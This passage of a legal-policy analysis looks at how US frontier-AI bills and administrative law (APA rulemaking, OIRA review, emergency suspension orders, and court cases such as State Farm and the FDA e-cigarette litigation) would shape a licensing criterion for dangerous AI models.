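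An unfavorable assessment would not block a release. The IVO would recommend corrective action, and the developer would have fourteen days to describe its response. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing reports, but it does not list failure to reach acceptable mitigation as a violation. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop the model.

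### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each suspension is an individual decision about a named developer and model. The section has no delayed start date, so the Secretary would, at least in principle, have this power from the day of enactment, six months before the first regulations were due.

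The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary determines that there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding for each renewal.

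A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has thirty days to decide it. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has until day 45 to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Once the order is final, the developer may sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

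An order under this section must describe what creates the risk and state the criteria for lifting the order, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to adopt a general test first. If the Secretary has "published methods" that bear on the finding, a technical assessment applying them must accompany the finding. A Secretary who has published no methods doesn't have to prepare an assessment, which discourages publishing them. It is unclear whether such methods count as regulations, which would need notice and comment. The section doesn't describe them as regulations, and section 3 gives the rulemaking power to the Under Secretary.

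Suppose that six weeks after enactment an evaluation shows that a new model gives biology students a ten-point gain. The Secretary could suspend the model, and the dispute would probably be about the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers any risk that exists now, even if an attack is years away, so almost every model that met the basic definition would qualify. The developer would reply that "imminent" must add a further requirement. The first few suspension orders, and the court's review of them, would settle more about the sample criterion than the framework regulations would.

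Outsiders might learn little from those orders. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order that lapses, although congressional committees would get a copy within three days. If a developer improved its safeguards during the 45 days and the order lapsed, other developers might never learn what had been wrong.

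The Secretary would also have to avoid setting general rules in these orders. If an order declared that every model with a ten-point gain presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the next developer would argue that it was a regulation issued without following section 553. The requirement in section 3 would make that objection stronger than it was in *Brown-Forman*, where the labor statute gave the agency more discretion. An order explaining why a particular model, with its particular safeguards, is too dangerous would be much less vulnerable to that objection, and the Secretary could still rely on its reasoning later.

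Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. When Rep. Lieu's office announced a separate bill on shutdown mechanisms, it complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. The FRONTIER Act would make such a restriction unenforceable if it rested in substantial part on catastrophic risk, but the department could still act under export law if its real concern were foreign access to the technology.

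### The bills of November and December

In November Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not joined. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports that the bill would set a federal minimum and add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), their newsletter comparison of the three main bills, calls it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The bill still relies on IVOs, so the assessors' own plans would still mostly settle the sample criterion.

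The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three bills that would create a full licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the administration's current practice. When *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) described that practice in October, its framework was still unpublished.

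This approval is a license under the APA, so each decision to grant or refuse it would be an adjudication. Before a model could go on sale, someone would have to decide whether a ten-point gain is material. If the statute told the regulator to set the threshold for a material gain by rule, the developer could know it before training. If the statute only required the regulator to approve safe models, the 1947 *Chenery* decision would let the regulator announce the threshold in its first refusal. The same choice remains if IVOs test the models, because an IVO can measure the gain, but the regulator must decide how much is too much unless Congress delegates that judgment as well.

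The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further toward general standards. It followed an outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government would set safety standards, and its own evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under this draft, the government could write the sample criterion as a general standard and measure compliance itself.

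One provision looks more like a condition on an individual company. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for evaluating frontier models, require developers to "specify" and "adhere to" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That wording suggests each developer would set its own limit and CAISI would enforce it. Two companies could then have different limits without anyone making a general rule.

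Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay is far more realistic for writing standards than the 180 days in the July FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Until the rest of the Act took effect, the only federal decisions on dangerous models would be individual ones. By the time the standards were ready, the Secretary might have to reconcile several earlier orders with them, and developers would have designed their safeguards around those orders.

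### Testing first and regulating later

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose a different sequence in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced models. A developer could not release such a model without joining the program and giving the department the information it requested. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan, based on what it had learned, for permanent federal oversight.

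The department could measure and report a ten-point gain without having to decide whether that result is acceptable, and the developer could still release the model as long as it had cooperated. With a year of results available, Congress would then choose the criterion or choose an agency to write one.

This approach addresses the agency's inexperience, which is the best argument for deciding case by case. It also keeps the agency from having to learn at the first applicants' expense. But for a year or more while the agency learns, the government could discover a dangerous model and have no power under the program to refuse it. The approach also depends on Congress acting on the plan when it arrives.

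### What a silent bill leaves to the agency

Some proposals contain little more than an open standard. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. Whoever enforces it has to decide what is reasonable.

A few words in a licensing statute can greatly change the agency's options and a developer's remedies. Suppose a bill said, "The Secretary shall approve a model that is safe." The Secretary could set criteria by regulation, or start deciding applications and let the criteria develop from those decisions. The Secretary could also decide applications on written submissions, because the sentence doesn't require a hearing on the record. If an application sat for months, the developer's only claim in court would be unreasonable delay.

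Suppose the bill said, "The Secretary shall establish criteria by regulation and shall approve a model that meets them." A developer could read the criteria before spending money on a training run, and would have a strong claim to a license if its model passed. But if a model met every published criterion and then showed a danger nobody had foreseen, the Secretary might have to approve it while amending the rule, unless the bill also provided a separate emergency power.

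Under the second version, Congress should also specify what happens to applications that arrive before the regulations exist. Murphy reasoned in *Chenery* that the SEC had to decide the application in front of it, whether or not it had a rule. A statute that makes regulations the only source of criteria undercuts that reasoning. It might mean that nobody gets a license until the rule is final, so that any delay in the rulemaking prolongs a ban on new models, or that developers may release models in the meantime and so benefit from delay. Congress could instead let the Secretary decide early applications under the statutory standard and require regulations by a fixed date. Adding that the Secretary may set criteria "by rule or by order" until then would give a court much less reason to repeat the Sixth Circuit's objection.

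## Making a criterion by notice-and-comment rule

An agency that wants one criterion to bind every applicant normally has to make it by notice and comment. For a rule with large economic effects, the process often takes two to four years, and much of that time passes before the public sees a draft. In return, the agency can settle an issue once and decline to reopen it in individual license cases.

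Suppose the agency turns the sample criterion into a regulation. It would then refuse a license to a model that gives adults with no university biology a ten-point gain over a search engine in a specified trial, unless skilled testers spend a hundred hours trying to get around the model's safeguards and fail.

### Evidence and the proposal

The agency has to start by gathering evidence, because it will later have to explain why it chose ten points rather than five or twenty. Somebody must recruit volunteers, run trials on several models, and ask biosecurity specialists what a gain on the stand-in procedure implies about a real weapon. This stage has no legal time limit unless Congress sets one.

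The APA requires little in a notice of proposed rulemaking. In the text that the National Archives reprints, the notice must cite the agency's legal authority and either set out the proposed rule or describe the issues. A newer version at OpenJurist also requires a link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words.

Courts require much more. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce (2012) describes asking his students to imagine drafting a proposal for a major rule that will survive a lawsuit. They conclude that it would take their team thousands of hours. One reason is that the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the people it affects had a fair chance to comment. An agency that proposed ten points could probably settle on twelve. But suppose it proposed to test models as companies serve them to customers, then adopted a final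 rule that required testing them after someone had downloaded and retrained the weights. Developers that publish their weights would object that they had no warning, and a court might well require another round of comments. The agency can lower this risk by describing both tests in the proposal and asking for comments on each.

Pierce quotes a study of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules which concluded that a rule must be essentially in final form when the agency proposes it. Evidently, not all agencies behave that way. Leahey counted the individual commands in rules instead of comparing whole documents, and found that only one-third of proposed obligations survived to the final rule (*Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*).

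The agency must also disclose its data. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit required agencies to reveal the studies behind a proposal so that outsiders could criticize them. But for a criterion about biological weapons, full trial records might show an attacker which steps a model explains best. Redacting the records carries legal risk, because in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) the same court faulted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for blacking out parts of staff studies on which it had relied. The safest course is to design the trial so that the ten-point figure rests on results the agency can publish in full, and to keep hazardous details out of the agency's reasoning.

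### White House review

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final rule. Each review can take up to 90 days. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, reports in *A note on rule reviews at OMB* that OIRA conducted 449 reviews in 2025 and that a review typically takes about two and a half months.

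According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's Spring 2025 Unified Agenda*, a rule is economically significant if it is likely to have an annual effect of $100 million or more. A licensing criterion for frontier models would easily meet that threshold. The agency would then have to estimate the rule's costs and benefits, including the benefit of making an unlikely catastrophe somewhat less likely, and almost any figure it chose could be challenged.

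OIRA often changes the rules it reviews. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 12 rules that OIRA had reviewed and found that 10 had been changed, five of them in the regulatory text. One change cut how long dietary supplement makers had to keep reserve samples from three years to two. White House staff could similarly change ten points to fifteen, and the agency would have to defend fifteen in court with evidence from its own record.

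In 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA review to independent commissions, and Americans for Prosperity's *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* counts SEC and FCC rules among those reviewed that year. Congress would therefore have to write an exemption into the statute to keep an AI regulator's rules out of White House review, because making the regulator independent would no longer be enough.

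Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. A new AI commission would have none to repeal. The order exempts rules concerning national security functions and lets the White House budget office exempt others, so adoption of the sample criterion could depend on whether that office accepted it as a security measure.

### Comments and the final rule

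The agency then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for complex rules, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) points out that courts have required agencies to answer only material comments, though Mark and Scher also write that the agency must respond to every one. An agency may give a single answer to a thousand similar letters. If a biologist showed that volunteers could guess half the stand-in procedure from the instructions, the agency would have to respond, but it could ignore a letter that merely called licensing tyrannical.

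The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but these statements have grown. Yackee and Yackee found that the average final rule from the National Park Service had 849 words up to 1975 and 4,014 in the following fifteen years. A 1959 rule addressed the public's views in one sentence and didn't mention whether anyone had submitted comments. A 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, devoted nearly 6,000 words to the comments. Writing a response that long takes staff time, but a developer would learn a good deal from it about what the agency thinks "material help" means.

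Before the rule can take effect, the agency must send it to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. A major rule ordinarily cannot take effect for at least 60 days, twice the APA's minimum, as GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) explains. Congress can cancel the rule by a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If Congress cancels the rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it. For example, if Congress rejected a ten-point limit, the agency probably could not lawfully issue a nine-point limit.

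Presidents seldom sign measures overturning their own agencies' rules, so a rule is most at risk just after a new president takes office. A new administration can also stop a rule that is nearly finished. In 2019 the Labor Department proposed changing a visa program, and in the last days of President Trump's first term it announced a final rule. President Biden's officials withdrew the rule before the *Federal Register* had published it, and the department issued a new version in 2022 (Hall Approved's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025*). If an AI agency started work on a rule in 2027 and took two years, a new administration could withdraw it in the same way in January 2029.

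### How a court examines the reasons

Someone will almost certainly sue over a rule this important. The leading case on how courts review rules is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had cancelled a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to comply mostly with automatic belts that people could detach, and the auto safety agency doubted that these would increase belt use much. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because a weakness in the belts was no reason to give up on airbags, and the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

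Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. If the AI agency's own trials showed that gains below fifteen points disappeared once volunteers moved from written planning to laboratory work, it would have to explain why ten points was still the right limit. *State Farm*, the airbag case, involved a repeal, so the agency would need equally good reasons, and another round of comments, to loosen or abolish the limit later.

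The hardest part of the rule to support with evidence is the link between a score on a stand-in procedure and the chance of a real attack, because nobody can test that link directly. To defend it, the agency would rely on *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which the Supreme Court decided eighteen days before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards by rule to assume, when they weighed a reactor's environmental effects, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, although no permanent repository existed. The Court upheld the rule without dissent, reasoning that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

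The commission had earned some of that deference by openly discussing the uncertainty, using the assumption for a limited purpose, and overestimating other releases in the same table. An AI agency should do the same. It would be safer admitting that ten points is a cautious choice within a wide range of plausible limits than presenting the number as a scientific finding. Even a court that deferred to the agency's prediction would not excuse a mistake in adding up the trial results, or a failure to answer a critic who found one.

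It also would not settle whether Congress had let the agency define "material help" at all. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, cites a 2010 Energy Department rule that defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. After *Loper Bright*, judges would choose the better reading themselves, unless Congress had clearly left that choice to the department. A sentence in the licensing statute directing the agency to define "material help" by regulation would remove most of the risk that a court would reject the agency's definition.

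### What a rule settles

A valid rule can remove an issue from individual license proceedings, even where the statute entitles each applicant to a hearing. The Supreme Court established this in *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956). The FCC had limited how many stations one owner could hold. On the day it adopted the limits, it dismissed Storer's application for another television station in Miami because Storer already had as many as the rules allowed. Although the Communications Act required a full hearing before the FCC denied a license, the Court held that the FCC need not hold one for an applicant that plainly did not meet a valid rule and gave no adequate reason for a waiver.

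On that reasoning, the AI agency could reject a model with a fourteen-point gain and inadequate safeguards without debating whether ten points was the right limit. The developer could dispute the measurement, ask for an exception, or challenge the rule in court, but it could not demand that the agency reconsider the limit in each application.

Vague rules avoid far fewer hearings. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued regulations defining such trials and refused hearings to companies whose evidence plainly fell short. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court approved this approach, which let the FDA deal with thousands of older drugs without a hearing for each. But the Court ruled that Hynson should have had a hearing because its studies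 might have met the standard.

The Court noted that some of the FDA's requirements were precise. For example, anyone could see from a study's plan whether it included a summary of its methods of analysis. Other requirements called for judgment, such as whether the method of choosing patients gave "adequate assurance" that they were suitable, and the FDA could less easily reject a study on those grounds without a hearing. The sample criterion also mixes precise requirements with ones that call for judgment. If a regulation merely repeated the word "adequate", every developer could argue that its safeguards qualified. Under the hundred-hour test, the parties would argue mainly about whether the testers were skilled and whether they had succeeded.

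*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) explains which issues an agency can fairly settle by rule instead of in individual cases. Officials deciding disability claims used to ask vocational experts whether the economy offered jobs that a claimant could still do, and similar claimants got different answers. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a table. An official finds the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, and the table shows whether suitable jobs exist. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, lost her claim under it. The Court upheld the table because officials still assessed each claimant's abilities individually, the number of jobs in the national economy did not depend on the claimant, and a claimant could still show that the table did not fit her case.

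By the same test, the agency can define "untrained person" and set the baseline by rule, but it must still decide whether a company's safeguards work when it reviews that company's application. The benefit of a rule will be smaller if Congress lets the agency decide applications without a formal hearing, as the APA usually permits. The agency would still save staff time and avoid repeated argument, but it would have few long hearings to shorten.

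### How long rules take

Studies of rulemaking time disagree mainly because they measure from different starting points and count different rules. GAO's 2009 report covered 16 significant rules, chosen at random from a handful of agencies, and measured from the day each agency estimated it had begun work. The rules took just over four years on average. The average was about one year at the SEC, three at the Transportation Department, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the FDA. The fastest rule, on electronic forums for shareholders, took eight months, while an FDA rule on prescription drug labels took nearly fourteen years. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

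The closest parallel to AI in that sample is the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on human space flight, which also dealt with a new technology, a few companies and a license. The rule took 23 months, split about evenly between the periods before and after the proposal. Congress had set a deadline of June 2006, and the agency published the final rule that December. The agency had fewer issues to dispute than an AI agency would, because Congress had largely barred it from regulating the safety of the people on board.

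Yackee and Yackee used a far larger sample, 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued from 1950 to 1990, to test the "ossification" thesis. This is the widely held view that courts, Congress and the White House have burdened rulemaking so heavily that it has stopped working. Through 1975, the department finished about 90 percent of the rules within a year of proposing them. After 1975, it finished only 65 percent within a year and needed two years to reach 90 percent. Rulemaking had slowed, but only 17 rules took five years or more, and the department completed nearly nine in ten proposals in both periods. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little support for the thesis.

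Pierce answered them that most rules are uncontroversial and go through quickly, and that ossification affects only the hundred or so economically significant ones each year. He also objected that they had started timing the rules too late. In the EPA study he cites, which covered 90 rules, the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Both objections are fair, but Pierce then applied the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department's rules and concluded that most of them had taken six to eight years, which is hard to reconcile with his point that ordinary rules are quick.

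He also acknowledged that nobody had systematically timed a large sample of economically significant rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen has since tried. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports the group's finding that such rules took about two and a half years from their first appearance in the government's published agenda, and almost four at the EPA. The average exceeded four years when the agency began with an advance notice asking for ideas, though Legal Planet cautions that agencies may use these notices mainly for rules that are difficult anyway. These figures are the best available guide to how long it would take to make an AI criterion, which would be expensive for developers and bitterly contested.

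A rulemaking can run late even with strong political support. In late July 2025, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The repeal was one of the administration's priorities, and the EPA planned to finish it in September, but the final draft did not reach OIRA until January 7, 2026, according to Capstone's *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump’s Regulatory Ambition*.

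### Whether rules can keep up with AI

Mark and Scher argue that this process is too slow for AI. They add up the two OIRA reviews, the comment period, and up to 208 days to get approval for information requests under the Paperwork Reduction Act. That act applies when an agency asks the same questions of ten or more people or companies. They expect new models and safety techniques to make the criterion outdated by the time the process ends. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from parts of all three procedures.

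Older technology rules give them some support. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, as *Legal Considerations* recounts. Eventually the measure became useless, and the controls were ineffective at best for several years. A criterion based on a ten-point gain over a search engine could become just as useless if search engines began to answer with frontier models.

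Mark and Scher make a serious legal mistake when they write that the APA requires notice and comment for interpretive rules, general statements of policy and rules of procedure, as well as for substantive rules. Section 553(b) exempts the first three unless another statute requires notice or a hearing, and their own list of exemptions, a few lines later, includes them. They seem to have confused the duty to invite comments with a separate duty, in section 552, to publish such documents. The mistake makes the agency look more constrained than it is, since it doesn't have to wait for comments before publishing advice on how to run a trial. The sample criterion would still need notice and comment unless some other exception applies, because a limit that by itself requires the agency to refuse a license is a substantive rule.

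Their paperwork estimate is also a poor measure of added delay. The steps they list take 208 days before the final 60-day White House review, so the full sequence would take longer than they state. But an agency can do much of this work during the rulemaking, because the proposed rule can also serve as the public notice of the information request.

Removing procedures might save less time than hoped. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. If the agency spends two years deciding what its trials mean, exempting the rule from White House review by OIRA will not shorten that work.

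Congress can speed up that earlier work by setting a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act would with its 180-day limits. Officials told GAO in 2009 that rules with statutory deadlines may move faster, partly because other rules have to wait. *Legal Considerations* adds that Congress can shorten the comment period, drop it, or waive OIRA review. For example, GAO's 2026 report cites the pandemic relief law, which required the Small Business Administration to issue loan rules without the usual notice. Another law lets the Energy Department issue some efficiency standards as "direct final rules", which take effect unless someone objects. That would not help with a ten-point limit, because an adverse comment from a single developer could force the agency to withdraw the rule.

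Without such a law, the agency's main way to skip the proposal is the APA's good-cause exception, which applies when notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". An agency using the exception usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. GAO found that 128 of the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025 were interim or direct final rules with no prior proposal, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Fifty-five of the 128 responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued two to ten such rules a year. GAO did not judge whether the agencies were right to skip the proposal.

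Courts read the exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit wrote that it should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced", and struck down an interim rule, issued without prior comment, that would have let a manufacturer keep selling diesel engines that exceeded a pollution limit if it paid a penalty. The same court had allowed the exception in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), where the government adopted rules without prior comment for revoking the certificates of foreign pilots it considered security threats, although more than a year had passed since the September 11 attacks.

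An AI agency would have a good argument for skipping notice and comment if it found that several models due for release within weeks all gave the same dangerous help. It would probably lose if its only reason was that two years is a long time in AI, because that reason would apply to every rule it made. Mark and Scher also suggest relying on the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. That exemption might cover a rule about who abroad can use a model, but it is a much weaker basis for a rule about what a company may sell to U.S. customers.

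## Making a criterion through individual license decisions

An agency that doesn't want to wait years for a rule can start deciding applications and develop a standard through the reasons it gives. The FDA did this with flavored e-cigarettes, and in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected most of the manufacturers' complaints. But in August 2026 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the FDA should have used notice and comment, so this method carries more legal risk than the 1947 *Chenery* decision suggests.

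### From application to court

The APA leaves most of the procedure to the licensing statute and the agency. Typically, a developer files an application with its test results, and staff check that the application is complete. Specialists examine the evidence and may ask for more. A senior reviewer writes up the findings, and an official signs an order granting or refusing the license. If the agency refuses, the APA requires it to give prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds.

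A developer may be able to appeal a license decision to the head of the agency before going to court. It must appeal first only if a statute requires it, or if the agency's rules require it and suspend the decision during the appeal.

Judge Huie (2026), in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, describes how one company went through this process. Drip More makes e-cigarette liquids under the brand Candy King, in flavors such as Strawberry Bubblegum. In September 2020 it asked the FDA to authorize 64 products. FDA staff reviewed research on flavors and teenagers and concluded that sweet flavors carried a known risk. They searched the application for strong evidence that Candy King helped adult smokers quit or cut down more than tobacco-flavored products did, and found none.

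The FDA refused Drip More's application in October 2021 and attached the staff's technical review, which explained why the agency wanted this comparison. A randomized trial or a study that followed users over time would suffice, and the FDA would consider other evidence if it was reliable enough. Drip More sued a month later. The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in August 2026, almost six years after the company applied.

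Drip More had also submitted a plan for keeping its products away from minors, but the FDA had not evaluated it. The court accepted the FDA's reasons for not doing so and added that any error would have been harmless, because the company had not shown that its plan differed from measures the FDA had already found ineffective. A court does not send a case back when the agency's mistake clearly did not affect the procedure or the result.

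The reasons in an order matter to more people than the result does. An agency must treat similar applicants alike or explain why it hasn't, though its past orders bind it less tightly than Supreme Court decisions bind a trial court. The APA allows an agency to cite an order as precedent against someone else only if it has indexed the order and made it public, or if that person had actual and timely notice of its terms.

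### Three applications that define "material help"

Suppose a statute contains the sample criterion but defines none of its terms. Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, apply for licenses in turn. All three have weak safeguards and test their models on adults with no university biology, so the only dispute is about material help.

Volunteers using Alder's model complete 30 percent of the steps in a harmless laboratory procedure, compared with 20 percent for volunteers who have only a search engine. The agency refuses the license. Birch would learn very little from an order that said only that ten points is too much. The order is more useful if the agency explains that the model helped volunteers work out why an experiment had failed, that the search engine could not do this, and that failed experiments are what usually stop beginners. Other developers then know that help with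 troubleshooting counts and that a ten-point gain from it is disqualifying, but not whether a five-point gain would be.

Birch's volunteers score twelve points higher than the search-engine group on a written planning test but do no better in the laboratory. If Alder's ten-point gain were the whole standard, the agency would refuse Birch a license. Instead it grants the license and explains that Alder's gain mattered because it got people further in practical work. After this decision, material help means help that improves people's performance in the laboratory.

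Cedar's gain in the lab is only four points, and its lawyers cite both earlier orders. But nearly all of that gain comes at the step where most people give up. Nine volunteers in a hundred finish the whole procedure with Cedar's model, compared with two using a search engine. The agency refuses the license. It explains in its order that its concern in both earlier cases was how close a person could get to a working product, and that the share of volunteers who finish measures this better than the average number of steps completed.

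After three decisions, the agency has a better measure than the ten-point limit it might have put in a regulation at the start. It found this measure because Cedar's results exposed a weakness in the old one. But Cedar may have trained its model to stay well below ten points before learning that the agency now used a different measure. The agency could not safely have used Birch's order to warn Cedar of a limit on finishers, because that limit would have played no part in deciding Birch's case and would have invited the objection that succeeded in *Brown-Forman*.

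Suppose that two years later, laboratories that take orders online can do most of the bench work, so planning has become the hard part. The agency now wants to refuse to license a model much like Birch's. It can do so under the change-of-position doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The FCC had generally not treated an isolated swear word on television as indecent, but it changed its policy and found two of Fox's awards-show broadcasts indecent. The Court upheld the change 5–4. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

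Under *Fox*, the agency could abandon the reasoning in Birch's order by acknowledging it and describing what had changed in laboratories, but it could not refuse the next applicant without acknowledging that it had licensed Birch.

### The FDA's review of flavored e-cigarettes

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires FDA authorization before a company can sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In deciding this, it must consider how likely existing users are to quit and how likely other people are to start. The statute doesn't specify how many smokers must quit to make up for one teenager who starts. An AI agency whose only statutory standard was "safe" would face the same kind of gap.

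In 2016 the FDA brought e-cigarettes under the act by regulation. It let products already on the market stay there while their makers prepared applications, and the deadline eventually became September 9, 2020. Meanwhile, it told companies what to send. Oldham (2024), in *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, lists five occasions:

- In October 2018, an FDA presentation stated that no specific studies were required and that a company might succeed without new clinical ones.
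- In June 2019, the FDA issued 52 pages of guidance, in which it did not "in general" expect long-term studies and indicated that observational studies might show whether users quit smoking.
- In September 2019, it proposed a rule in which it described the information in marketing plans as "critical" to judging how people's tobacco use would change.
- In October 2019, officials at a public meeting asked companies to explain how they would keep products from minors.
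- In January 2020, the FDA announced that its enforcement would concentrate on flavored products sold in cartridges.

Companies had applied for nearly 6.7 million products by the deadline, according to CSP Daily News' *FDA Reviews 99% of Tobacco Applications*. The number was so high mainly because each combination of flavor, strength and bottle size can be a separate product. The FDA's table shows about 8 million e-cigarette products for the fiscal year that ended three weeks later, including late arrivals, and more than 17 million for the following year. A single company submitted almost all of those 17 million, and the FDA rejected its submission. The agency says in FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications* that its figures are generally accurate to within 10 percent. By May 2026 it had acted on nearly 27 million tobacco products of all kinds, according to Koplow (2026), in *CTP Acting Director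 Statement*.

Many applications failed early because they were incomplete. Of those it decided on the merits, the FDA refused nearly all that involved flavors other than tobacco. Manufacturers presented evidence that the FDA had denied applications for more than 1.2 million flavored products, according to the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). By May 2026 the FDA had authorized 45 e-cigarette products across all flavors.

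The FDA usually gave the same reason it gave Drip More. Because sweet flavors attract teenagers, a company had to show that its flavored product helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one did. Courts call this the comparative-efficacy standard. Some companies had submitted surveys, as the 2019 guidance seemed to allow, but the FDA found that the surveys did not compare flavors or follow people over time. It stopped reading an application once it found this evidence missing, so it never evaluated the marketing plans it had called critical.

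### Unfair surprise and changes of position

Two makers of flavored liquids, Triton and Vapetasia, challenged the FDA's refusals in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In January 2024, ten of the sixteen judges who heard the case ruled for the companies. Judge Oldham wrote that the FDA had sent manufacturers on a "wild goose chase" by telling them which studies they could omit, then refusing their applications because those studies were missing. He rejected the FDA's defense that it had qualified its guidance and never promised anyone a license. In a later case, the Fifth Circuit (2024) summarized part of the ruling as finding that the FDA had not given fair notice of a rule requiring long-term studies.

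The Supreme Court threw out that decision on April 2, 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, with a unanimous opinion by Justice Samuel Alito. The companies had alleged four changes of position, and the Court applied the test from *Fox*. It first asked whether the FDA had changed its position. If so, the Court would ask whether the agency had shown awareness of the change, given good reasons for it and considered serious reliance interests.

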